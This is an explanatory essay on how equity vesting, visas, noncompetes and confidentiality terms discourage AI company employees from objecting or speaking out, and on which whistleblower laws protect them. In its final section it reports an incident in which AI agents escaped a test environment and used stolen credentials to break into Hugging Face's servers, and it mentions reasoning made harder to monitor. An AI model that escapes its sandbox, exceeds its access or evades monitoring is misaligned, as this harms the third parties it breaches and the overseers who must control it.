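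OpenAI's employees still depend on tender offers to sell their equity. 李, in *IPO前再套现*, a report on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, put the latest at about $7 billion. It let current and former employees sell part of their holdings at a company valuation of $852 billion, and brought the total for three tenders to more than $15 billion. Many current and former employees therefore have far more cash than their predecessors had when OpenAI's exit papers threatened their equity.

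Employees who could sell none or only part of their stake are waiting for a public listing. OpenAI filed confidentially to go public in 2026, but it has pushed its target from that autumn to 2027, the Miami Herald reported, citing CNBC. An OpenAI researcher who stays until the listing so that she can afford to object does not know how long she will have to stay.

### Rivals, buyouts and noncompetes

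A company that badly wants a researcher can offer a buyout, a payment in cash or equity that replaces what she forfeits by joining. In the example above, $600,000 from the rival would cover the engineer's whole loss at six months. Her current employer may respond by paying more. Muppidi's *OpenAI’s Stock Compensation Reflect Steep Costs of Talent Wars* reports that OpenAI signalled it would do so. Strong demand for AI staff therefore gives employees somewhere to go, but it also increases the unvested equity they would leave behind.

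Buyouts are most useful to an employee who objects to one particular company. If she thinks her employer is careless and a competitor is not, she can move to the competitor and be paid well. Coxon moved from OpenAI to Anthropic and later concluded that both were acting irresponsibly. After that, any AI company in the race that made up his losses would also have asked him to do the work he objected to.

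A person in his position does not have to take a nonprofit salary, because many AI engineers could find well-paid work in ordinary software or finance. If the engineer in the example left after 18 months for a $500,000 job outside AI, she would lose $2.5 million before tax by month 48, compared with a loss of $3.3 million if she went to the nonprofit. That is a large loss, but she would still earn far more than most people.

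A noncompete term could stop an employee from accepting a rival's offer, because it bars her from working for a competitor for a set time after she leaves. California law voids nearly all such terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are based there, so most of their staff can resign and immediately start work at a competitor, as long as they do not take trade secrets with them.

English law is less generous to employees, because courts there will enforce a noncompete that goes no further than is reasonable to protect the employer's legitimate interests. An employer can also put someone on garden leave, paying them through their notice period but keeping them away from work. Google DeepMind is headquartered in London, so its staff there could face either restriction if their contracts include it. If the engineer in the example had to spend six months on garden leave, she would keep her salary, but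 the delay in earning the rival's equity could cost her up to $600,000, or much less if her old grant kept vesting.

Someone leaving the industry for good loses little from a noncompete. Garden leave may affect her more if she wants to speak out. Until it ends, she is still an employee with duties of loyalty and confidentiality, so she may have to delay a timely warning for months.

### Contractors and lower-paid staff

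Almost all of these figures describe people with large equity grants. Much less is publicly known about the recruiters, office staff and junior support workers whom AI companies employ directly. Hill.com's estimates suggest that nearly everyone on Anthropic's payroll became a millionaire on paper when it listed. If so, even its lower-paid employees may lose a lot by leaving, but the estimates do not show how much of each person's stake had vested. Other companies may not spread equity as widely.

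Even less is known about contractors, including those who label data or review disturbing material for AI companies through outside firms. They often receive no equity from the company whose models they work on, so the formula includes only their lost wages minus whatever they can earn elsewhere. A contractor on $25 an hour who needs four weeks to find another full-time job loses $4,000. That is about 0.1 percent of what the engineer gives up by joining the nonprofit after 18 months, but the contractor, who lacks the engineer's $1.8 million in vested equity, may not be able to pay the rent.

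## How closely does a work visa tie an employee to an AI company?

An engineer on an H-1B visa can usually move from one AI company to another fairly easily, because the visa requires a sponsor but lets her change sponsors. Resigning without a new job is far riskier, and being dismissed for speaking out can be worse still, because she may have had no time to look for another sponsor. Her visa is therefore a weak reason to stay at a company she thinks is careless, but a much stronger reason to keep quiet or to delay quitting until another employer has agreed to sponsor her.

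### The 60 days after an H-1B job ends

The grace period of up to 60 days starts only when the job ends. An engineer who plans to resign can look for a new sponsor first, and she may not need the grace period at all if the new employer files its paperwork before she leaves. If her company dismisses her without notice, she has to find a sponsor and have it file before the period runs out, and she will probably have to explain to interviewers why she lost her last job.

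The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) created the grace period in *Retention of EB–1, EB–2, and EB–3 Immigrant Workers* (2016), a rule that took effect in January 2017. A worker must use the days consecutively and gets them only once in each approved period of stay. A new approval, such as one for a new employer, brings a new allowance. The grace period does not allow her to work, and DHS can shorten or refuse it in individual cases, as Shen (2026) pointed out for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, in *Comment on NPRM to Eliminate Post-Termination Grace Period for Certain Nonimmigrant Workers*.

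A new employer can keep an H-1B worker in the country by filing its own H-1B petition for her. She can start work as soon as it files, without waiting for approval, provided the petition is not frivolous. The new employer also avoids the annual lottery for new H-1B visas if the government has already counted her against the yearly cap, as it will have for almost anyone with an H-1B at an AI company.

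Universities and nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the cap, so they can sponsor even someone whom the government has never counted against it. An engineer who wants to do safety research at a nonprofit therefore faces no special legal barrier. But unlike a large AI company with immigration lawyers on call, a small nonprofit that has never sponsored anyone could struggle to file within 60 days. If she wants to spend a year writing or campaigning on her own, she may have no sponsor.

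An engineer who finds no sponsor in time has a few ways to stay. She can apply to become a visitor, which may give her longer to look but does not let her work. She can also enrol as a student or, if her spouse has a visa, become a dependant on it. DHS can grant a temporary work permit in "compelling circumstances", deciding case by case, but only to people who have an approved employer petition for a green card and are still waiting because of limits on the number of green cards.

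Otherwise she has to leave the country. If the government has already counted her against the cap, she can generally come back for whatever remains of her six years on the visa without entering the lottery again. But she needs a new sponsor to return, and in the meantime she has had to give up her home.

Her family has the same deadline, because the spouse and children of an H-1B worker usually hold a dependent status called H-4. Under the rules that DHS described in 2016, some H-4 spouses may work, including those whose partner has an approved green card petition. If the engineer loses her status, such a spouse also loses the right to work, so the family can lose both incomes. If she doesn't find a job within two months, her children may have to change schools and countries. A spouse who is a US citizen or has an independent visa eases this pressure, because the family then has somewhere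 to live and perhaps an income while she looks.

### How far a green card application survives a move

A green card gives its holder permanent residence, which does not depend on any employer. An engineer who gets one through her job normally does so in three stages. First, the employer obtains a labour certification by showing the Department of Labor that it could not find a qualified US worker. Next, it files an immigrant petition on her behalf. Finally, she applies for permanent residence herself once her turn in the queue comes.

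The DHS rule lets more of this work survive a change of employer the further she has got:

| Stage reached | What she keeps if she changes sponsor | What has to be done again |
|---|---|---|
| Labour certification, but no approved petition | Nothing | Everything, from the back of the queue |
| Petition approved less than 180 days ago | Her place in the queue | Certification and petition |
| Petition approved at least 180 days ago | Her place in the queue, and a petition that stays approved if the old employer withdraws it | Usually certification and petition |
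| Petition approved, and her own application pending for at least 180 days | The whole application, if the new job is in the same or a similar occupation | Only proof of the new job |

A worker who changes jobs keeps her place in the immigrant visa queue unless the government revokes her first petition for a reason such as fraud or a material error. DHS wanted workers to be able to change jobs "without fear of losing their place in line for immigrant visas", and it largely achieved this for those with an approved petition.

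The 180-day rule works a little like a vesting cliff. If the government approves an engineer's petition on March 1, she has a reason to stay until August 28, whatever she thinks of the work. The strength of that reason depends on how long she has held her visa. H-1B status normally lasts six years. She can extend it by a year at a time if her green card process began at least 365 days earlier, or by three years at a time if she has an approved petition and only the limit for her country of birth is delaying her green card. An engineer who leaves on day 170 in her second year loses little, because a new employer has time to start the process again, but one who does so near the end of her sixth year could lose the basis for her next extension if the old company withdraws the petition.

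People born in India and China stay in this position much longer than most. The US limits the total number of employment-based green cards each year and the share that can go to people born in any one country. So many applicants were born in India and China that they face long queues, and those born in India generally wait longest. Changing citizenship doesn't normally help, so an engineer born in Delhi who has since become a Canadian citizen still waits in the queue for India.

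How long a work visa ties an employee to an employer depends partly on where the employee was born. Suppose two engineers join an AI company on the same day with the same visa and the same equity grant. The one born in Kenya could have a green card by the time her grant has vested, while her colleague born in India could still be waiting after a second grant has vested. After a few years, he can change employers without losing his place in the green card queue, but he still needs an employer to stay in the country, even if he has several million dollars by then.

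The rule in the last row of the table also affects what kind of refusal is possible. An engineer whose own application is pending can move to another software job, perhaps one in AI safety, and keep her application. If she leaves engineering to become a journalist or full-time campaigner, she may lose an application that took years, because the new job is not in a similar occupation.

### Visas that tie people more loosely

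The H-1B is only one of the ways in which foreign staff come to work on AI:

| Route | Who has to back her | What happens if she leaves the company |
|---|---|---|
| US H-1B | An employer | Up to 60 days to find another sponsor, and she can start when it files |
| US O-1, for people of extraordinary ability | An employer or an agent | Up to 60 days, but she usually has to wait for approval before starting a new job |
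| US L-1, for transfers from a company's foreign office | That company | Up to 60 days, and a new employer has to use a different visa |
| US student work authorisation | Her university | She can take another job in her field, within a limit on total time unemployed |
| US self-petition for a green card | Nobody | The petition continues, but she still needs a right to stay while she waits |
| UK Skilled Worker | A licensed employer | The government usually cuts her stay to about 60 days unless she finds a new sponsor |
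| UK Global Talent | Nobody, once she has qualified | Nothing: she can change jobs, work for herself or stop working |

A senior Google DeepMind researcher in London who holds a Global Talent visa can resign in protest and stay in the country, but a colleague who resigns while on a Skilled Worker visa has about as long to find a new sponsor as someone on an H-1B in the United States. The visas that tie people least to an employer usually go to those with the strongest records, who also have the most savings and job offers. Junior staff are more likely to have the more restrictive visas, though a famous researcher may still be on an H-1B because her first employer chose it.

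Strong AI researchers can often self-petition for a green card, either on the basis of extraordinary ability or because their work is in the national interest, and no company can withdraw that petition. But a researcher born in India or China still has to join the queue for a green card, and she needs another visa while she waits, so the company keeps some influence over whether she can stay in the country during that time.

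A recent graduate on Optional Practical Training (OPT) can change employers quite freely, so her work authorisation does little to tie her to her current job. But to keep working after OPT runs out, she will probably need an employer to enter her in the H-1B lottery next spring, so she may hesitate to annoy her manager.

This variety makes the share of AI researchers born abroad a poor measure of visa dependence. It includes naturalised citizens and green card holders, who can resign without affecting their right to stay. Researchers who count conference authors often classify them by the country of their first degree, which is an even weaker indicator of immigration status. Counts of approved H-1B petitions at each company leave out people on student and O-1 visas, count people again when they get extensions, and mix AI researchers with other staff. An estimate of how many people at an AI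 company could not safely resign would require knowing how many have a temporary status that depends on the job, and how many of those have a spouse or a second offer to fall back on.

### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Most of the Trump administration's changes make it more expensive to hire a foreign worker for the first time. The best known is the $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas, which the president proclaimed in September 2025. Federal judge Leo Sorokin ruled against the fee in June 2026, in a case brought by 20 states (CBS News, *Judge voids Trump's $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas*). In July an appeals court refused to suspend his order (Raymond, 2026, *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*).

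The administration is still defending the fee. A White House spokesperson said a judge in Washington had already upheld a nearly identical order, according to California Telegraph's *US lawmakers cheer as court blocks USD 100,000 H-1B fee*. Legal 500's *Business Immigration Monthly* (2026) reported that in September the president extended the restriction to September 2027. The fee was still blocked in court when he renewed it, according to Anderson's *Trump Enacts New Immigration Policies Against H-1B Visa Holders* (2026). That autumn, the order was formally in force, but the government could not collect the fee.

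DHS is also trying to impose a similar charge by ordinary regulation, which could survive even if the courts ultimately reject the proclamation. Its August proposal, *Fee for Certain H-1B Petitions* (2026), would charge $103,265 for every petition that counts against the annual cap, including those for people with advanced US degrees. An engineer who already holds an H-1B that was counted against the cap should not trigger the fee by changing companies, because the cap no longer applies to her. The proposal would mainly affect students and other people seeking their first H-1B.

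The fee would narrow the choice of employers for graduates who need a visa. It is about 7 percent of the $1.5 million in stock that OpenAI paid its average employee in 2025, so a leading AI company could afford it. For a startup that pays an engineer $180,000, it is 57 percent of a year's salary. Nonprofit research organisations would not owe the fee if they are exempt from the visa cap. Still, a graduate who has doubts about the leading AI companies could find that few other private employers are willing to pay for her visa.

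Graduates may face another fee before they reach the H-1B lottery. DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), proposed in October, would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. If both proposals became final, the fees for someone who used two periods and then got an H-1B would total $203,265. If a company paid the OPT fees and required anyone who left early to repay them, a graduate who had used two periods could owe $100,000 when she resigned.

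Rules on how long foreign students may stay are changing too. In 2025, DHS's *Establishing a Fixed Time Period of Admission and an Extension of Stay* proposed admitting most of them for a fixed time. Previously, they could generally stay for as long as their studies and training lasted. Mullick (2026), in *New US visa rules from September 15 affect H-1B holders, international students*, reported new stay requirements for students and new forms for H-1B families from that date. Students now have more reason to keep track of their deadlines, whichever company they work for.

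### The proposal to end the grace period

For someone already working at an AI company, the most important proposal would abolish the 60-day grace period after a job ends. DHS published the proposal on September 11, 2026, and took comments until November 10. DHS argues that a worker's status should depend directly on the job for which the government admitted her, according to the official abstract in NoticeWatch's *Eliminating the Discretionary 60-Day Grace Period* (2026). The change would cover H-1B, O-1 and L-1 workers and their families. The law firm Fragomen explained that nothing changes until DHS considers the comments and issues a final rule, so a dismissed engineer still had her 60 days in mid-November.

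If the proposal becomes final, job loss will generally end her status at once, as it did before 2017, according to Seyfarth. Shen said she would probably rush to apply for visitor status. A new employer could still file a petition for her, but under current policy the government could not decide that petition until it had approved the visitor application, and she could not work while she waited. Alternatively, she could leave the country and wait for a new petition, a visa appointment and readmission. DHS acknowledges that some workers would lose income and that some could face deportation proceedings.

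DHS also expects the change to save its officials work. It counted more than 1.9 million petitions and applications since late 2017 for which they might have had to check whether a grace period applied. Shen replied that the department had not shown how many of those needed more than a first look. *Ending H-1B Grace Period Fails Cost-Benefit Test* (2026), from the technology industry group CCIA, also opposed the change. Both organisations speak for employers who want to hire these workers, so their view of the overall cost deserves some caution. Their account of what happens to a dismissed worker is more reliable, because it follows from public rules.

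The proposal would barely affect an engineer who resigns after a new sponsor has filed for her, but one dismissed for a memo or an interview would have no time to find a new sponsor. It would not make dismissal more likely, but it would greatly increase what she would lose, so it would discourage objection inside the company more than it would discourage a well-planned move to a rival.

A further proposal could remove one advantage of staying with the same employer. Officials now generally defer to their earlier decision when the same employer asks to extend the same worker's visa. The government wants to end that practice, according to Law360's *Feds Propose More Scrutiny For Visa Extension Petitions*. A worker who stays in her job would then face a fresh review at each extension, much as she would if she moved.

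### What the company controls, and what protects her

The state makes a visa holder dependent on her employer by tying her right to stay to her job. It also sets how long she has to find another job if she loses this one, and how long she must wait for a green card. The company can benefit without threatening anyone, because an engineer who knows the rules will be careful not to risk her job. Whether a rule made by the state can amount to coercion by an employer is a separate question.

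The company still decides whether to sponsor a visa holder for a green card and when to start, and starting a year late can add a year to an Indian engineer's wait. It can withdraw her petition when she leaves. It can also dismiss her immediately or give her two months' notice, and the notice would roughly double the time she has to find a new sponsor. A manager who reminds a critic that the company has not yet filed her petition is using the government's rules to threaten her.

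Employers as a group do not seem to want workers who can't change jobs. Business lobbies are defending the grace period because it lets their members hire one another's staff quickly. That is good evidence of what companies want from the labour market, but not of how a particular company would treat an employee who embarrassed it.

US immigration law protects H-1B workers against some retaliation. An employer must file a labour condition application before hiring an H-1B worker, with promises about matters such as pay and working conditions. It may not threaten, blacklist or dismiss a worker for reporting that it broke those promises. If a worker loses her status because of such retaliation, DHS can treat it as an extraordinary circumstance and let her extend her stay or change to another visa.

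This protection is limited because a new employer has to file the petition for an H-1B extension, and the rule gives the worker no separate right to work. The rule also generally can't extend her stay past the six-year limit. One commenter on the draft rule worried that a worker would have to show her complaint to her next employer, and suggested letting her submit the evidence in a sealed envelope. DHS refused because the employer has to vouch for everything in its petition. A worker who uses the protection may therefore have to tell a prospective employer that she reported her previous one.

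The protection is also too narrow to cover most of what an AI worker might want to report. It covers an engineer whose company dismisses her for revealing that it underpays its H-1B staff, but not one dismissed for revealing that it skipped a safety test, because the company made no promise about safety tests in its labour condition application. Other whistleblower laws may protect the second engineer, but a retaliation case usually takes far longer than 60 days, so she could have to leave the country before she wins.

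## What may AI employees say, and what protects them if they speak?

In the United States, a former AI employee who hasn't signed a nondisparagement agreement can usually say publicly that she thinks the company's work is dangerous, but she usually can't publish the internal evidence. The law often protects her if she takes that evidence to a government agency. This protection mostly applies when the evidence suggests that the company has broken a law, and many of the dangers that worry AI researchers don't involve illegal conduct.

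### What different promises cover

A confidentiality duty protects information, such as model designs, unpublished test results and product plans. Employees normally accept one when they join, and it continues after they leave. Trade secret law protects some of the same information even without a contract. A nondisparagement term restricts criticism instead. Some agreements also forbid employees from revealing what they signed, as OpenAI's exit papers did until 2024.

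Suppose an engineer leaves after seeing a model fail a safety test and then talks to a journalist:

| What she tells the journalist | Confidentiality duty | Nondisparagement term | Secrecy about the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| She thinks the company is reckless | Allows it | Forbids it | Allows it |
| The model failed an unpublished test in March | Forbids it | Probably forbids it | Allows it |
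| She signed a promise not to criticise the company | Usually allows it | Usually allows it | Forbids it |

If the company drops its nondisparagement terms, she can give her opinion but still can't mention the test. This may be one reason people who resign in protest often give strong warnings with few details. In one week of February 2026, at least four senior people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, several of them very publicly, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher at Anthropic, posted a two-page, footnoted letter warning that "the world is in peril". An outsider can't easily tell whether someone who writes like this has no evidence or isn't free to share it.

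Legislators have the same difficulty, because a witness who has left an AI company can describe what he fears but may have to leave out the documents that would persuade a sceptic. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, was due to testify to the New York City Council on October 5 alongside AI company representatives, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council's speaker had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward.

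### Where US law overrides the contract

Rule 21F-17, the SEC rule behind the whistleblowers' 2024 complaint about OpenAI, also bans threats to enforce a confidentiality agreement against someone who wants to report to the agency. An employer can break the rule without silencing anybody. In its first case of this kind, in 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over the wording of a confidentiality form, although it knew of no employee the form had stopped from reporting. OpenAI's point that it never took back anyone's equity would therefore not have been a complete defence.

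The rule covers only reports to the SEC that concern securities law, so it does not cover interviews with journalists. A report about safety can qualify, because a company that misleads investors about its safety testing may be breaking securities law. Anthropic has made many more statements to investors since it decided to list its shares. But a company does not mislead investors if it openly tells them it is building something that might escape human control.

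US labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer breaks that law just by offering staff a severance agreement that broadly bans them from criticising the employer or disclosing the agreement's terms. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without endorsing all of the Board's reasoning. In 2025 the Board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that interpreted the ruling broadly. That did not overturn the ruling, but the Board often changes its doctrine when its membership changes, so a departing employee would be unwise to rely on the ruling. It also does little for senior researchers, because the law excludes most supervisors and managers. The law also may not protect employees who complain that a model could help someone build a weapon, because that complaint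 is not obviously about working conditions.

California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, bars employers from using nondisparagement terms to stop staff from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, such as harassment. Staff can discuss these acts with anyone, including journalists. Employers must also give departing employees at least five business days to consider a separation agreement and tell them that they may consult a lawyer. The seven days OpenAI allowed in 2024 would normally have met that minimum. Employers may still keep the amount they pay a departing employee confidential.

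Federal trade secret law has a similar exception. An employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or a government official, but only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law.

None of these rules clearly helps an engineer who thinks a lawful project could kill a great many people. An otherwise valid nondisparagement term may bar her from saying so in public, and she can't safely show confidential evidence to anyone outside the company.

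### The "Right to Warn" letter

Thirteen current and former AI employees asked companies to close this gap themselves. Their open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, appeared on June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI began releasing people from its exit terms. Eleven of the signatories had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because those focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that concerned them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to make four commitments:

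- Not to enforce any agreement that forbids criticism over risk, or retaliate by withholding vested financial benefits.
- To give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
- To let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

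The last demand is the hardest for a company to accept, because a researcher might decide too quickly that the other channels had failed and publish something that could help a competitor or an attacker. But without some version of it, a company that ignores an internal warning can also keep the evidence for that warning from the public indefinitely.

All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously, while five of the seven who had left the company gave their names. Thirteen signatories are too few to prove much, but this pattern is what one would expect if people feared dismissal more than anything the company could do to them after they left.

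### What companies have promised

In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic, too, had included nondisparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that the company had never tied them to vested equity and had begun removing them in June. He said people who had signed were free to reveal that they had, and he regretted that some agreements had been unclear about this. He also said Anthropic would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

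This arrangement was milder than OpenAI's, because employees who refused to sign kept the equity they had earned. It still limited what the public could learn about a company that was asking to be trusted on safety. McCandlish's promise covered only safety concerns, so former employees had less assurance if they criticised anything else.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a similar commitment to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it manages severe risks. It promised not to use nondisparagement terms in ways that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly, and not to stop anyone from disclosing that such a term existed. It also described a process for staff to report breaches of the policy anonymously. OpenAI has published a policy on raising concerns, in addition to the hotline it described to senators in 2024.

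Employees can use a published policy to hold the company to its word in public. But a policy is weaker than a contract or a statute, because the company can usually rewrite it and an employee dismissed in breach of it may have no right to sue. Policies also tend to protect sharing evidence much less than expressing opinions, because a company that gives up its right to stop criticism normally keeps its right to protect confidential information.

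### What California's SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) partly closes the gap for dangers that break no law. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026 only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to qualify, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Leading companies have trained much stronger models since, so the list is probably longer now.

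How far the law protects an employee depends on her job and on what she reports:

| Law | Who is protected | What they can report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's general whistleblower law | Any employee | A suspected violation of law, including SB 53 | A government agency, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or fix it |
| SB 53's extra protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, even if no law is broken | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a similarly protected colleague with power to act |
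| EU whistleblower rules | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, among others | A suspected breach of the AI Act | The company, the authorities and, in some circumstances, the public |

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control. A fall in the company's equity value does not count as property damage, so an employee can't use the law to report that a scandal might make the company's shares worthless.

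The definition leaves out some very large harms, including a cyberattack that a person directs the model to carry out, however many victims it has, and a danger that would kill hundreds of people in separate incidents. New York's whistleblower law, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, covers a serious danger to even one person. The institute also worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't calculate whether a new kind of risk meets the threshold. The standard is fairly generous, since an employee needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the risk qualifies, but she may not want to risk her job on how a court would apply it.

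It is also unclear who counts as responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents. These include some thefts of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so the group might include everyone who works on information security, or it might include only a few members of a safety team. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticised the definition as too narrow, while Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, argued that much depends on how the state interprets it. The definition may exclude an engineer who trains models, even one who knows more than anyone else about a danger.

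The California law does not cover contractors. Early drafts did, but legislators removed that coverage, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. The Institute for Law & AI considers this a serious omission because AI companies often use contractors to look for dangerous behaviour in their models. These workers rarely hold much equity, but they can lose their income for reporting what they find.

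#### The skipped safety test

SB 53 gives ordinary employees more protection than the dispute over definitions might suggest. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. If the framework promises a particular safety test and the company skips it, it has broken the law. Any employee with reasonable cause to believe this has happened can report it to the government, whether or not she works on safety. She can also report the company if she thinks it has misled the public about its catastrophic risks.

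An employee's protection depends partly on how much her company has promised and how specifically, because vague promises leave her with fewer violations to report. If the company's framework never mentioned a test, skipping that test may be lawful. The company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of a material change.

California's SB 53 does not give anyone the right to share confidential evidence with a journalist. It also exempts employees' reports from public records requests. An engineer's report to the attorney general could be fully protected and still lead to no action, because the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, as the Institute for Law & AI observes.

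#### If the company retaliates

An employee who sues under SB 53 must first show that her protected report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. This helps her a great deal, because the company has most of the records. A court can also grant temporary relief while the case continues, and must consider whether the dismissal would deter her colleagues from speaking up. For an engineer who would otherwise have 60 days to find a new visa sponsor, getting her job back quickly could matter more than damages.

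The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, less than 1 percent of the stock that OpenAI paid its average employee in 2025. A lawsuit is a much stronger deterrent, because a court can award damages and legal fees, and a dismissed employee's unvested equity may be worth millions.

Large developers must also let covered employees report dangers anonymously inside the company. They must update the person who made the report every month and share reports with officers and directors every quarter, except any whom the report accuses. Someone who can use such a channel has less excuse for telling nobody, because an anonymous report puts little of her equity at risk. The anonymity is weaker on a team of four, where the details of a report may reveal who wrote it. A covered employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but she needs reasonable cause for her belief to be protected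 from retaliation. Someone with an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore lose her job if the company worked out who she was.

### Europe and Britain

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. It protects a much wider group than California's SB 53, including contractors, former employees and relatives who might suffer retaliation at work. Without that protection, an engineer whose husband works at the same AI company might keep quiet for his sake. The Institute for Law & AI criticises California for leaving families out.

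The directive also protects an employee who goes public if she has first reported to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action within the time allowed, usually three months. She can go public immediately if she reasonably believes there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, or that the authorities are unlikely to deal with the problem. A contract can't take these rights away.

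The EU's whistleblower directive covers only reports of breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a company that ignores a serious one may be breaking the law. Because the directive works through the national laws of EU countries, it could protect a researcher in a Paris office but would probably be little help to one whom the same company dismissed in San Francisco.

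Google DeepMind's London staff are outside the EU, but British law protects workers who disclose that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if nobody has broken the law. It sets no minimum number of potential deaths. Disclosures to the press must meet stricter conditions than disclosures to an employer or regulator.

### The federal bill

A similar protection could become U.S. federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025 to stop employers from punishing staff who report "AI security vulnerabilities or AI violations". The bill counts a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety as a violation, even if the company has broken no other law. It has no threshold of 50 victims, and it would protect contractors as well as employees. His office wrote in *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower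 Protection Act* that restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements were discouraging current and former staff from going to the federal government, including Congress.

The bill is not law. Its latest action, according to WTFVote's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, was its referral to the Senate's health, education, labour and pensions committee on May 15, 2025. It has support from both parties, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman to back it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. But Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists only one of the committee's 23 members as a cosponsor. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

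Even this bill would mainly protect reports to the government and within the company. An employee who gave confidential evidence to a newspaper or an outside safety group would still be taking a serious risk.

### The October 2026 dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR, an independent nonprofit that evaluates AI, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact at the company; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

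OpenAI said that the three researchers had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, ABC News, 2026). The company told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations, but it did not disclose what they were (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

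The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said the company told him only verbally that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

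Wang said OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, that Wang had been given access for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it, but IT had not done so. They wrote that the executive's messages appeared in her inbox alongside her own, and that when she opened a sensitive one by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

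Responding to rumours, the three also deny in the letter that they leaked to The Information, which had reported on September 1 that a technique behind OpenAI's Astra model could make its reasoning harder to monitor. They point out that the article undermined Balesni's efforts to get AI companies to agree on limits for such models. They say he had discussed that work with board members and senior executives, and had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

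Wang acknowledges that she opened a message she should not have seen, so OpenAI had something to investigate. If she reported it as quickly as she says, dismissal seems harsh, unless the company knows of something worse. Korbak's case is harder to judge because, as the letter acknowledges, OpenAI was developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation "in real time". He could have broken a rule while sincerely trying to follow it, or done something that was only later deemed a violation. OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish personnel details, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether it punished carelessness with information or unwelcome safety work.

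If Korbak's account is right, SB 53 would probably not have protected what he did, because the law covers reports of danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and METR is a private organisation. Balesni's conversations with executives are closer to what the law covers, but he would have to show that he reported a qualifying danger and that the report contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove that it would have dismissed him over its information policies anyway.

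OpenAI had already dismissed two other researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, in 2024 over alleged leaks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Aschenbrenner later said his alleged leak was a document about safety that he had shared with outside researchers for feedback. OpenAI dropped its nondisparagement terms that year, but its control over confidential information still lets it dismiss people whose work involves talking to outsiders.

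The uncertainty matters to the remaining employees even if OpenAI was right. An engineer who does not know which conversation led to Korbak's dismissal may see some risk in every conversation with an outside evaluator, including those her manager has approved. The three did not ask for their jobs back, but they did ask OpenAI, among other things, to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI could do this without conceding anything about why it fired them.

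## Do these pressures amount to duress or only inducement?

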